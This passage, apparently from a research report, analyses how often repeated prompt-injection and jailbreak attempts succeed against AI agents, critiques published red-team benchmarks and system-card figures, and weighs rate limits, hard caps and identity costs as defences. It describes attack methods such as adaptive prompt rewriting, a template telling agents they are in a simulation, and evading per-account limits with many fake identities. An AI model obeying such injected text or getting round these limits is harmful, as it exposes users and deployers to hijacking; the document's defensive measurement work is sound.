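| 5 | 30% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 2% | 1.3% |
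| 50 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |

By attempt 50, h_j has fallen by a factor of ten, although p hasn't changed in any scenario. Eventually only the hardest scenario matters. Biroli found that reaching this point took more attempts with larger sets of harmful requests.

Selection can also hide learning. Suppose the attacker in this example improves, so that p grows by a tenth with every attempt in every scenario. By attempt 10, p has risen from 20% to 47% in the easy scenarios and from 1% to 2.4% in the hard ones, but the average h_j has fallen from 10.5% to 4.2%.

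A success rate that falls over repeated attempts is weak evidence that attackers run out of ideas. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks came early. With one attack program that refines its prompts in steps, the first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. The study concludes that further refinement brings diminishing returns. That is true on average, but selection alone could produce the same pattern if the easiest cases succeed first and leave the harder ones for later steps.

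The cause matters when the attacker's situation changes. If selection explains the decline, an attacker who moves to a new scenario starts again at 10.5%. An attacker who has run out of ideas needs a new technique, which someone else may publish. An attacker may also apply what they have learned to the next target, which would make h_1 higher there than it was on the first target.

### Success by attempt number

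In recent experiments, h_j has both risen and fallen over successive attempts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected hostile instructions from live websites and tested them on browser agents in 1,024 scenarios. After each failure, a program rewrote the instructions based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. Against an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate was 4.0% on the first attempt, 78.9% within eight and 93.6% within 64. h_j was therefore 4% on the first attempt, then averaged about 19% over attempts 2 to 8 and about 2% over attempts 9 to 64.

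A fixed p for each scenario can't explain the rise. If p averages 4%, the chance of success within eight attempts is at most 28%, however p varies across scenarios. But the first attempt used generic text, while a capable model wrote the later ones for the specific scenario, so some of the rise may come from the better writer rather than from learning from failed attempts. The later decline is probably due in large part to selection, since only a fifth of the scenarios were still unbroken after eight attempts.

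In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a group of cooperating AI agents as the attacker, which made up to 320 attempts in each of 100 simulated scenarios. An attempt was a single response from the target model after reading the planted text. The attacker's goal was to make the model take an unrelated action, not necessarily a harmful one. The table shows the results for attacking agents running on Gemini 4 Argon. The last two columns give the constant h_j that would produce the measured change.

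| Model under attack | Success within 150 attempts | Success within 320 attempts | Average h_j, attempts 1–150 | Average h_j, attempts 151–320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% | 0.09% | 0.16% |

Selection should have lowered h_j for all four models, but for the three most resistant ones it stayed level or rose. For Gemini 4 Argon, the result at 320 attempts is also above the range that Singh and Singh's method allows. If p were fixed within each scenario, a 13% success rate within 150 attempts would imply at most 26% within 320, however p varied between scenarios. With only 34 successes, chance could explain the difference. But even an interval that makes no assumption about how p varies between scenarios assumes that p stays fixed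 within each one, so an adaptive attacker's success rate can exceed it.

A result also applies only to attackers of similar ability. Attacking agents that ran on any of the three Flash models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. A tester with only those attackers would have recorded 15,000 failures, and the usual upper bound on the success rate after zero successes would not have covered the stronger attacker. Kurakin and colleagues ran all these tests without the separate defences normally used with Gemini models, so the figures describe the models and not Google's products.

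### Isolating the effect of learning

A tester can separate learning from selection by running the same attacker with and without memory. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) did this in three scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per sequence. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 sequences when it could see its earlier attempts and the agent's replies, and in none of 36 when it could not. Memory also keeps an attacker from repeating an idea, so the difference includes the benefit of more varied attempts as well as the benefit of learning from failures.

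Other attackers have gained nothing from adapting. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker model that revised its jailbreaks over ten turns did worse than independent repeats of its first turn would have done. The researchers estimated the repeats' success with the plug-in estimator, which tends to be too low, so the true advantage of starting afresh was probably larger. An attacker who keeps revising a poor idea can do worse than one who tries a new idea each time, so a test should include both.

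How much an attacker can learn depends on what they see after a failed attempt. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash read the target model's reasoning, its success rate against that model within 150 attempts rose from 27% to 39%. A real attacker may see much less. Someone who plants instructions in an email often learns only whether the stolen data arrived, and can't tell whether the agent refused the instructions or never opened the message. Tests that return the agent's full reply after every failure may therefore show faster learning than such an attacker could manage.

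An agent's memory can make repeated attacks less successful. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker succeeded in 57% of sequences when each attempt started a new session, and in 31% when the agent remembered the earlier attempts. But longer contact doesn't always favour the defender. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single hostile prompts with attacks spread over a conversation. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate was 18% for single prompts and 73% for conversations. Against Amazon's Nova Lite, it was 35 percentage points lower for conversations than for single prompts. The single-prompt and conversation tests used different attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation.

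### From 11% to 81% on held-out tasks

An attacker can also learn from practice attempts before making the first real one. CAISI demonstrated this in the same project as its 25-attempt experiment. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against it using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workspace, then tested those attacks on held-out user tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

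The testers held tasks back, so the attacks can't have succeeded merely by fitting the tasks the team had practised on. Testing on unseen tasks is right because an attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings, which nobody had designed them for.

The 11% therefore reflected the old attacks as much as the agent. A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test as developers train models to resist it, and a falling success rate on that set may not mean that new attacks would succeed less often. A low success rate on published attacks is closer to a lower bound on a deployer's risk than to an estimate of it.

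The experiment doesn't show how success depends on the number of attempts. CAISI doesn't report how many times the team failed while developing its attacks, so we can't estimate h_j for the development phase. The 81% is the success rate of a finished attack and is best treated as h_1 for a well-prepared attacker. An attacker using the old attack would need 15 attempts to reach 81%, even if p were 11% in every scenario. If attackers prepare on a private copy of the agent, the deployed system has no record of their failed attempts.

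The 81% also cannot be combined with the 25-attempt result, because that result came from repeating each attack unchanged and used a different set of attacker goals.

### When one attack works everywhere

An attack that carries over to new tasks also breaks the assumption that scenarios succeed or fail independently. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with an attacker that started with an empty list of strategies. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts when the list stayed empty, and in 95% when it recorded each success for use in later scenarios. When it recorded successes, the result for each scenario depended on which ones it had already broken.

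For a company with many agents, this changes the size of the worst outcome more than the average. Let s be the chance that an attacker finds an attack that works widely. If each agent falls with probability u when such an attack exists and v when it doesn't, then

average chance of compromise = s × u + (1 − s) × v

In both of the following cases, 1,000 agents each face one attempt, and their average chance of compromise is 1%. In the first case, the agents fail independently. In the second, s is 1%, u is 50% and v is 0.505%.

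| | Independent failures | Shared attack possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised agents | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 49 |
| Chance of at least one compromise | over 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Chance of at least 100 compromises | less than 1 in 10^60 | 1% |

The averages are equal, but a mass compromise is practically impossible in one case and has a one-in-a-hundred chance in the other. If V is the variance of the success rate that all the agents share, the variance of the number compromised among N agents with average m is

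N × m(1 − m) + N(N − 1) × V

The last term grows with the square of N, so even a small shared risk dominates in a large fleet. The shared risk is also easy to miss, because in 99 cases out of 100 the company that has it sees only about five compromised agents, which is fewer than the true average.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates this kind of event. Attempts start at random times, and their chances of success follow a curve for a model with safeguards. When somebody releases a universal jailbreak, every attempt under way switches to the curve for a model without safeguards, so h_j rises for all attackers on the same day.

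Attacks can also succeed in the same scenarios across agents without using the same text. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiments, the program attacked seven agents separately and succeeded against all seven in 27.7% of the scenarios. If the outcomes had been independent, the success rates against each agent would imply about 12%. Some combinations of page and attacker goal were easier to attack on every agent, but this doesn't give an attacker one text that works against all of them.

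A single attack text is more likely to work on a whole fleet if the agents all use the same model. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them unchanged in the same scenarios. The replays succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on and in 12% of trials against the other two. Using several models could therefore limit the damage from a single attack, but not reliably, because sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials.

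To estimate s, a tester needs separate searches by teams that don't share their results. Adding more scenarios doesn't improve the estimate, because a single search either finds a widely effective attack or doesn't. If ten equally capable teams all fail to find such an attack, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another team like them would succeed is still 26%.

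## What published tests of agents show

Much of the published evidence on repeated attacks against recent agents comes from one security firm, Gray Swan. It ran two large public competitions, turned successful entries into fixed benchmarks, and built Shade, a program that learns to write attacks. Anthropic's system cards include results from the benchmarks, Shade and its own browser test. A 2% success rate means something different in each test because the tests differ in what counts as an attempt, whether the attacker adapts, which safeguards are running and how many scenarios are included.

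| Test | One attempt | Attacker | Safeguards | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming challenge, 2025 | One attack by a participant, though the headline rates count sessions | People with live feedback | Rules in the agent's instructions | 44 |
| Indirect prompt injection arena, 2026 | One chat, in which the agent takes one turn | People with live feedback | None described | 41, with results for 37 |
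| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | One run against a stored attack | Fixed list | Claude without injection filters, rivals through public endpoints | 28, later 37 |
| Shade, coding | One of 200 attacks per scenario | Program trained against earlier models | Results with and without | 40 |
| Shade, computer use | One of 200 attacks per scenario | Program trained on the test scenarios | Results with and without | 14 |
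| Anthropic's browser test | One of ten attacks per scenario | Adaptive at first, fixed by September 2026 | Results with and without | 389, later 129 and 110 |

### Two public competitions

The Agent Red Teaming challenge ran for a month in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every scenario. Participants saw each response immediately and could change their next attack, so the attempts weren't independent. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants had already practised on the other models, which may have inflated the success rate against it.

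Attacks succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The paper reports an average of 12.7% because it counts successes per user session, and a session can apparently include several attempts. That average combines direct attacks, which succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, with indirect attacks (hijacking), which succeeded in 27.1%. Using it to estimate the risk of hijacking would therefore understate that risk by more than half.

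Gray Swan then built the ART benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, using up to five for each pair of model and scenario. One query broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models. These rates are far above 3.4% because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model.

The second competition, which CAISI helped analyse, dealt only with hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks. Each scenario began with a ready-made conversation, and the participant wrote the text for one email, file or web page in it. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several tools. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action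 and its final reply gave no sign of this.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats, a rate of 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten of the 13 models ran with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) switched off, so their results may not apply to the same models with thinking on.

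Participants could read the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to produce. Few real attackers would have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn. But a more capable attacker with the same information could still do better than these participants.

The concealment requirement also lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives a combined rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met the criteria in only 24% of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, so its combined rate of 0.5% corresponds to harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an organisation that loses money whether or not the agent's reply mentions the transfer.

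One attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, and it needs only small changes between scenarios. A single participant contributed all 63 successful versions. A scenario counted if the template succeeded once on any model, so the count of 21 shows how widely the template can work but not its success rate.

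Dziemian and colleagues also reran up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario. Attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half of the time. An attacker may therefore need hundreds of attempts to find a text that works on Opus 4.5, but that text then has at least about a 50% chance of working on another agent doing the same job with the same model.

Attacks that worked on strong models also often worked on weaker ones. The 44 benchmark attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of successful attacks on weak models, as this one is, is therefore an easy test for a strong model.

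### Why success per attempt is not ASR@k

Using the 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 as p in the formula overestimates the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on this model in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. The results exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round. If p were 0.5% in every scenario, 324 attempts would produce at least one success 80% of the time. Participants succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

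ASR@k weights every scenario equally and allows the same number of attempts in each. A competition's success rate instead weights each scenario by the number of attempts participants make in it. Suppose participants make 900 attempts in a scenario where the attack never works and 100 in one where it works half of the time. They succeed 50 times in 1,000 attempts, so the rate per attempt is 5%, but ASR@1 is 25% and ASR@10 is 50%. If they instead make 100 attempts in the first scenario and 900 in the second, the rate per attempt rises to 45%, although neither the agent nor the attack has changed.

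The rate per attempt also counts every success after the first in a scenario. Participants reuse attacks that work, so one discovery can add dozens of successes in the same scenario. Throughout the arena, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Dziemian and colleagues take this as confirmation that even the more robust models remain susceptible under sustained attack. But repeated successes in the same few scenarios would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that attacks kept succeeding in new scenarios at a steady rate.

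Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates from the competition data, which they defined as identical texts sent to the same model in the same scenario, so the data can't show what happens when an attacker sends the same email again. Participants also decided which chats to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, and 12.8% of these succeeded. The published rates count all other chats, including those never submitted, as failures, so the rates are too low if participants left out some of their successes.

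The 35% describes what a crowd achieved with uneven effort, so it isn't an ASR@324 either. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, which for Opus 4.5 means an average of 75 to 90 attempts per person across all the scenarios, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Estimating what one attacker could achieve would require the organisers to publish each participant's attempts in order, separately for each model and scenario. Analysts could then estimate the hazard h_j from first successes, as with any other attack log.

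Competition results can also look more precise than they are, because pooling attempts hides how few scenarios they cover. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for tool-using assistants (95% interval 4.68% to 4.96%), based on at most 18 scenarios.

### Stored attacks at 1 and 15 attempts

System cards come closer to ASR@k because they give the chance of success within a stated number of attempts. For its July 2026 card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a new Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks that were chosen because they worked on many models. In September, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The last column below shows the result of applying the simple formula to each single-attempt rate.

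| Model | Version of the benchmark | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

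The formula's predictions are too high in every row, as expected when p varies between scenarios. Rounding accounts for the gap for Fable 5.1, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the prediction is almost twice the measured rate. The comparison between developers also depends on k. An attack on GPT-5.6 Sol was about 15 times as likely to succeed as one on Opus 5 in a single attempt, but only ten times as likely within 15 attempts.

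The July results for Opus 5 may come from very few scenarios. If p were 5.3% in one scenario and zero in the other 27, the averages would match the published figures of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15. The average could then never exceed 3.6% (one scenario in 28), however many attempts the attacker made. But as with Opus 4.5, the published averages would also fit a very low p, rather than zero, in the other scenarios.

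Gray Swan tested the Claude models without filters against prompt injection, but tested other developers' models through public endpoints that may have had extra safeguards. If they did, the comparison understates how robust Claude is relative to the other models. The choice of attacks can also bias the comparison. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable for this reason, and in September it left such models out.

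Fixed attack sets also become outdated. Anthropic has stopped reporting ART because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The newer benchmark has already changed once, and Opus 5's measured risk within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% in less than six weeks. The September version added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. It was also the first to include fallbacks, in which a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests passes the request to an older model. Anthropic found that fallbacks didn't weaken Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, so the new scenarios and attacks more likely explain the increase.

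Changes to a test's rules can affect the result even more. On ART, The Decoder reported a 63% success rate against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 puts the figure for Opus 4.5 at 16.5%. The later figure covers only indirect attacks in 19 scenarios and follows corrections to the grading, and the thinking setting may also differ. The same card gives 14.8% for Opus 4.6 without thinking and 21.7% with it. In earlier Claude models, thinking had lowered the success rate, and Anthropic could not explain the reversal. However, the difference amounts to little more than one of the 19 scenarios.

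The lowest rates are based on very few successes. Anthropic's separate counts for the runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and those that went to a fallback model add up to five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% bounds on the underlying rate would be about 0.03% and 0.15%. These bounds also apply only to the stored attacks. Developers probably know most of these attacks by now, because Gray Swan gives each developer the ones that worked on its own models so that it can make later models more robust.

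### The same agent against a stronger attacker

Stored attacks can't respond to the model under test. Shade is a more adaptive program that combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and advice from human experts. Its coding version is not fully adaptive, because Gray Swan trains it on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new model, with 200 attempts in each scenario. It doesn't learn from its failures against the new model, so its attempts are closer to independent draws than a human attacker's are.

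In February 2026, no coding attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded, either at one attempt or within 200. The published percentages for other models are consistent with that test using the same 40 scenarios. If it did, the upper 95% bound on the success rate within 200 attempts is 7.2%. Attacks on the same model succeeded far more often in computer use, where the agent works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. With thinking on, they succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

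These percentages fit the 14 scenarios that later cards report, so the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them. The 95% bounds for 11 out of 14 are 53% and 94%. The safeguards nearly halved the attacker's chance of success on a single attempt, but the evidence that they help against 200 attempts is weak. Even if they protected three scenarios and exposed none, chance alone would make all three changes favourable one time in eight.

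Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real deployments, because this attacker had been optimized against Claude and the test scenarios were simple. The results also depend heavily on which version of the attacker, Shade, is used. Gray Swan supplied a stronger version for the computer-use test after the old one had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with thinking on. Against Opus 4.6 with thinking off, the old version succeeded in 7.1% of scenarios within 200 attempts, and the new one succeeded in 85.7%.

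Something similar happened with Opus 5 in coding. The table shows results with thinking on.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September, original attacker, fallbacks on | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, fallbacks on | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, fallbacks and injection filter on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

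The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% probably comes from the fallbacks, because Claude Opus 4.8, which is much easier to hijack, answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in that test. Claude Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its result was almost the same in both months. The much larger rise to 90.93% came after Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Some of these attacks hijacked Opus 5 itself, so the fallback model wasn't the only vulnerable model.

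The last row of the table matters most when an attacker can retry. The injection filter checks what a tool returns before the model acts on it. It cut the success rate per attempt by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. A defence like this needs another measure that stops the attacker early.

The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the Fable 5.1 agent and in 38 of 40 scenarios. All of these successes came through the fallback model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anyone deploying this agent still faces the overall rate, because an attacker gains just as much from hijacking the fallback model. Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

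### When a few scenarios hold all the successes

From July 2026, Anthropic reported two numbers for each Shade test, the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Together they show how concentrated the risk is. In computer use, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking succeeded, about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt independently had a 0.54% chance of success, we would expect at least one success within 200 attempts in 66% of scenarios. The measured figure was 7%.

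The browser test shows the same pattern with more scenarios. It runs the agent in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, with ten attacks in each scenario. In July, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 with thinking and without safeguards succeeded, but all the successes were in 11 of the 129 scenarios. ASR@10 was therefore 8.5%, while the formula gives 31%. In those 11 scenarios, more than 40% of attacks succeeded, so an attacker who knew which ones they were would seldom need many attempts.

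With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the attacks succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. If each scenario is treated as one independent test, the upper 95% bound on ASR@10 is 2.3%. This bound applies to ten attempts and to attacks like those in the test, some of which were written for older models. The September version, for example, used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

The browser tests also measure the success rate only of attacks the agent has seen. In February, Anthropic left out injections that the model never viewed, and in July it selected scenarios in which the model would always view the injection. A real agent may never open the page that contains the attack, so a deployer needs to estimate separately how often it will. Most of the published rates don't estimate how often agents are compromised in everyday use.

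### What developers disclose

When the Opus 4.6 card came out in February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only AI developer that published such numbers. Its later article on Opus 4.8 said other developers' cards lacked the separate results for coding, browsers and other settings that Anthropic's card gave. Other developers may have changed their practice since. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts are public because Anthropic, a competitor, included them in its card. Kurakin and colleagues' results for Gemini 4 Argon at 150 and 320 attempts come from a research paper on attack methods.

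More detailed disclosure also makes errors easier to find. In September, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier Shade results as "without thinking" when a changed default setting had left thinking on. For Opus 5 without thinking in computer use, the attack success rate rose from the published 0.39%, with successes in one scenario, to 3.57% in the corrected test, with successes in four. The corrected test also introduced fallbacks, but these are unlikely to explain the increase, because the rate with thinking on fell slightly.

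The card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls it more resistant to prompt injection. This ranking helps a buyer choose between the two models, but estimating the risk of a particular deployment requires the counts for each scenario.

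## Rate limits and lockouts

A filter like the one Anthropic tested on Opus 5 makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but a persistent attacker can still get through. A deployer can also reduce the attempt budget, which is the number of attempts an attacker can make before time, money or a defence stops them. A rate limit restricts the number of attempts per minute, day or month. A hard cap sets a total for each identity, such as an account or an email address, and a lockout ends that identity's access once it reaches the total. These rules only count attempts, so they work even if nobody can tell that an input is hostile. Bans for suspicious behaviour depend on how well the deployer detects attacks.

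### What a rate limit delays

An attacker limited to r attempts a day can make k = r × T attempts in T days. If p is 0.5% and the limit is ten a day, an attacker can make 300 attempts in 30 days and has a 78% chance of at least one success. Halving the limit to five a day lowers the 30-day chance to 53%, but it reaches 78% after 60 days.

A rate limit therefore lowers the final risk only if the attacker's time is also limited. The developer might fix the weakness, the attacker might give up, or the targeted secret might expire. Expiry helps less if a new secret replaces the old one. With ten attempts a day and a new password every week, the chance that any particular password leaks is 30%, but the chance that at least one of four passwords leaks is still 75%. Changing the password weekly mainly limits how long a stolen one remains useful.

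The closing date is usually uncertain. If the window has a one-in-30 chance of closing at the end of each day, it lasts 30 days on average, but the attacker's chance of success is 61%, compared with 78% for a window that always lasts 30 days. Each extra day adds less to the chance of success than the day before, so closing ten days early lowers it by more than closing ten days late raises it.

AI companies' published rate limits are mostly too high to affect this kind of attack. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on the lowest standard tier can send 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5. If an attempt takes ten short requests, a customer could make 1,000 attempts in two and a half minutes. The tier's monthly spending cap of $500 would pay for 10,000 attempts at five cents each.

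Another weakness of these limits is that they apply to the provider's customers rather than to individual users. Anthropic sets them for each customer organisation, and OpenAI sets its own for each organisation and project. If a shop builds an assistant on one of these services, an attacker who chats with the assistant uses the shop's allowance. OpenAI advises developers to set their own daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for users who exceed it.

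Consumer products have tighter limits. In September 2026, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send 5 to 45 agent messages to GPT-6 Astra every five hours. An attacker who kept this up all day could make 24 to 216 attempts, with an 11% to 66% chance that at least one succeeds if p is 0.5%. Weekly limits may reduce these numbers, but the more expensive Pro plans had no five-hour limit.

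### Which scenarios a hard cap protects

With a hard cap of K attempts on one identity, the risk is ASR@K however long the attacker waits. A tester can measure this risk, rather than forecast it, by making at least K attempts in each scenario. But the cap protects some scenarios much better than others, for example when p is 30% in a tenth of them and 0.1% in the rest.

| Attempts allowed | Weak scenarios (p = 30%) | Strong scenarios (p = 0.1%) | All scenarios |
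|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63.2% | 66.9% |

Lowering the cap from 1,000 attempts to ten protects the agent in most of the strong scenarios, but ten attempts are still enough to compromise it in the weak ones. To protect those, the deployer has to lower p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, for instance by removing one of the agent's tools.

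Whole models differ in the same way. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested a program that rewrites its prompts after each failure. Within ten attempts, it succeeded on every harmful request to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and on 96% of those to the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so a cap of ten would have stopped almost none of these attacks. *ContextualJailbreak* concludes that caps can do much more for stronger models. A cap also adds little to the filter on Opus 5. The attacker's average success rate against that filter was 18.21% per attempt, so a cap of three would leave a risk between 18% and 45%, depending on how p varies across scenarios.

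*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score for attacks that gives full credit for success on the first query and less for success on later ones. A deployer who allows only ten attempts needs the success rate within ten attempts (ASR@10) instead, because the limit blocks any later success, however much credit the score would give it.

### Several identities

An attacker with I identities gets I × K attempts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers, includes the ability to get around quotas and rate limits among the factors that determine an attacker's query budget. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. One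 reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. With that many accounts, a limit of ten attempts per account per day would allow 200,000 attempts a day. Few attackers have the resources of an AI company, but resellers sell this kind of access.

The price of an identity matters more for ordinary attackers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a fake phone verification cost an average of $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID, in the year to July 2025. The table shows what $100 would buy if each attempt also cost five cents and p were 0.5%.

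| Price per identity | Attempts per identity | Total attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 10 | about 1,300 | 99.9% |
| $0.26 | 1 | about 320 | 80% |
| $4.93 | 10 | 180 | 59% |
| $4.93 | 1 | 20 | 9.5% |

A strict cap and an expensive identity work well together, but neither is enough alone. Real costs could be higher than in the table, because a service may also ask for a payment card and some verifications fail. The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Costs could also be lower, because anyone attacking a free public assistant pays nothing per attempt while the company that runs it pays for the model.

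Phone checks can also leave attackers room to retry. OpenAI requires one before a customer creates a first API key, the credential that lets software use its models, but according to its *What does phone verification look like?*, opening an ordinary account generally doesn't require one. OpenAI accepts the same phone number up to three times, so a cap of ten attempts per account would allow 30 per number.

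### How passwords differ

Limits on password guessing are the obvious model for limits on agents. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one password or code generator on an account. The service must then disable that password or generator until the user registers it again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the number of people who would need to recover an account. Agencies may set a lower limit.

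An attacker with a hundred guesses at a random six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of success, compared with 39% for a hundred attempts on an agent with a p of 0.5%. To match the code, the agent would need a p of one in a million. A tester would need about three million attempts without a success to establish that with 95% confidence.

An attacker can send an agent the same text again and get a different result, whereas a wrong password stays wrong and a guesser has to try another. Fingerprint and face checks are a closer comparison, because sensor readings vary and an impostor who fails once may pass later. NIST allows such a system to accept at most one impostor in 10,000 when tested with impostors who make no special effort to fool it. After five consecutive failures, or ten if the system also checks for fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. The overall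 limit is 50 failures, or 100 with the check for fakes. If the attempts were independent, an impostor would get through at most 0.5% or 1.0% of the time, respectively. NIST still requires a physical device as a second factor.

NIST recommends that services disregard earlier failed logins once the user logs in. This is safe for passwords because a guesser can't log in without the password. The same rule would be dangerous for an agent, because an attacker can easily give it a harmless job between attacks. If each completed job reset the count of failed attacks, the attacker would never reach the cap.

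### Practice away from the target

Password researchers distinguish online guessing, where the attacker tries passwords on the live service, from offline guessing, where the attacker has stolen the file of scrambled passwords and tests guesses on their own computers. A login limit affects only online guessing. *Pushing on String* estimates that an attacker can make up to about a million guesses per account online and at least 100 trillion offline.

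An attacker can practise on a copy of an agent by paying for access to the same model, opening a second account with the same product or, if the developer has released the model's weights, running it privately. The copy's instructions and tools may differ from the target's, so an attack that works on the copy may fail on the target. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time.

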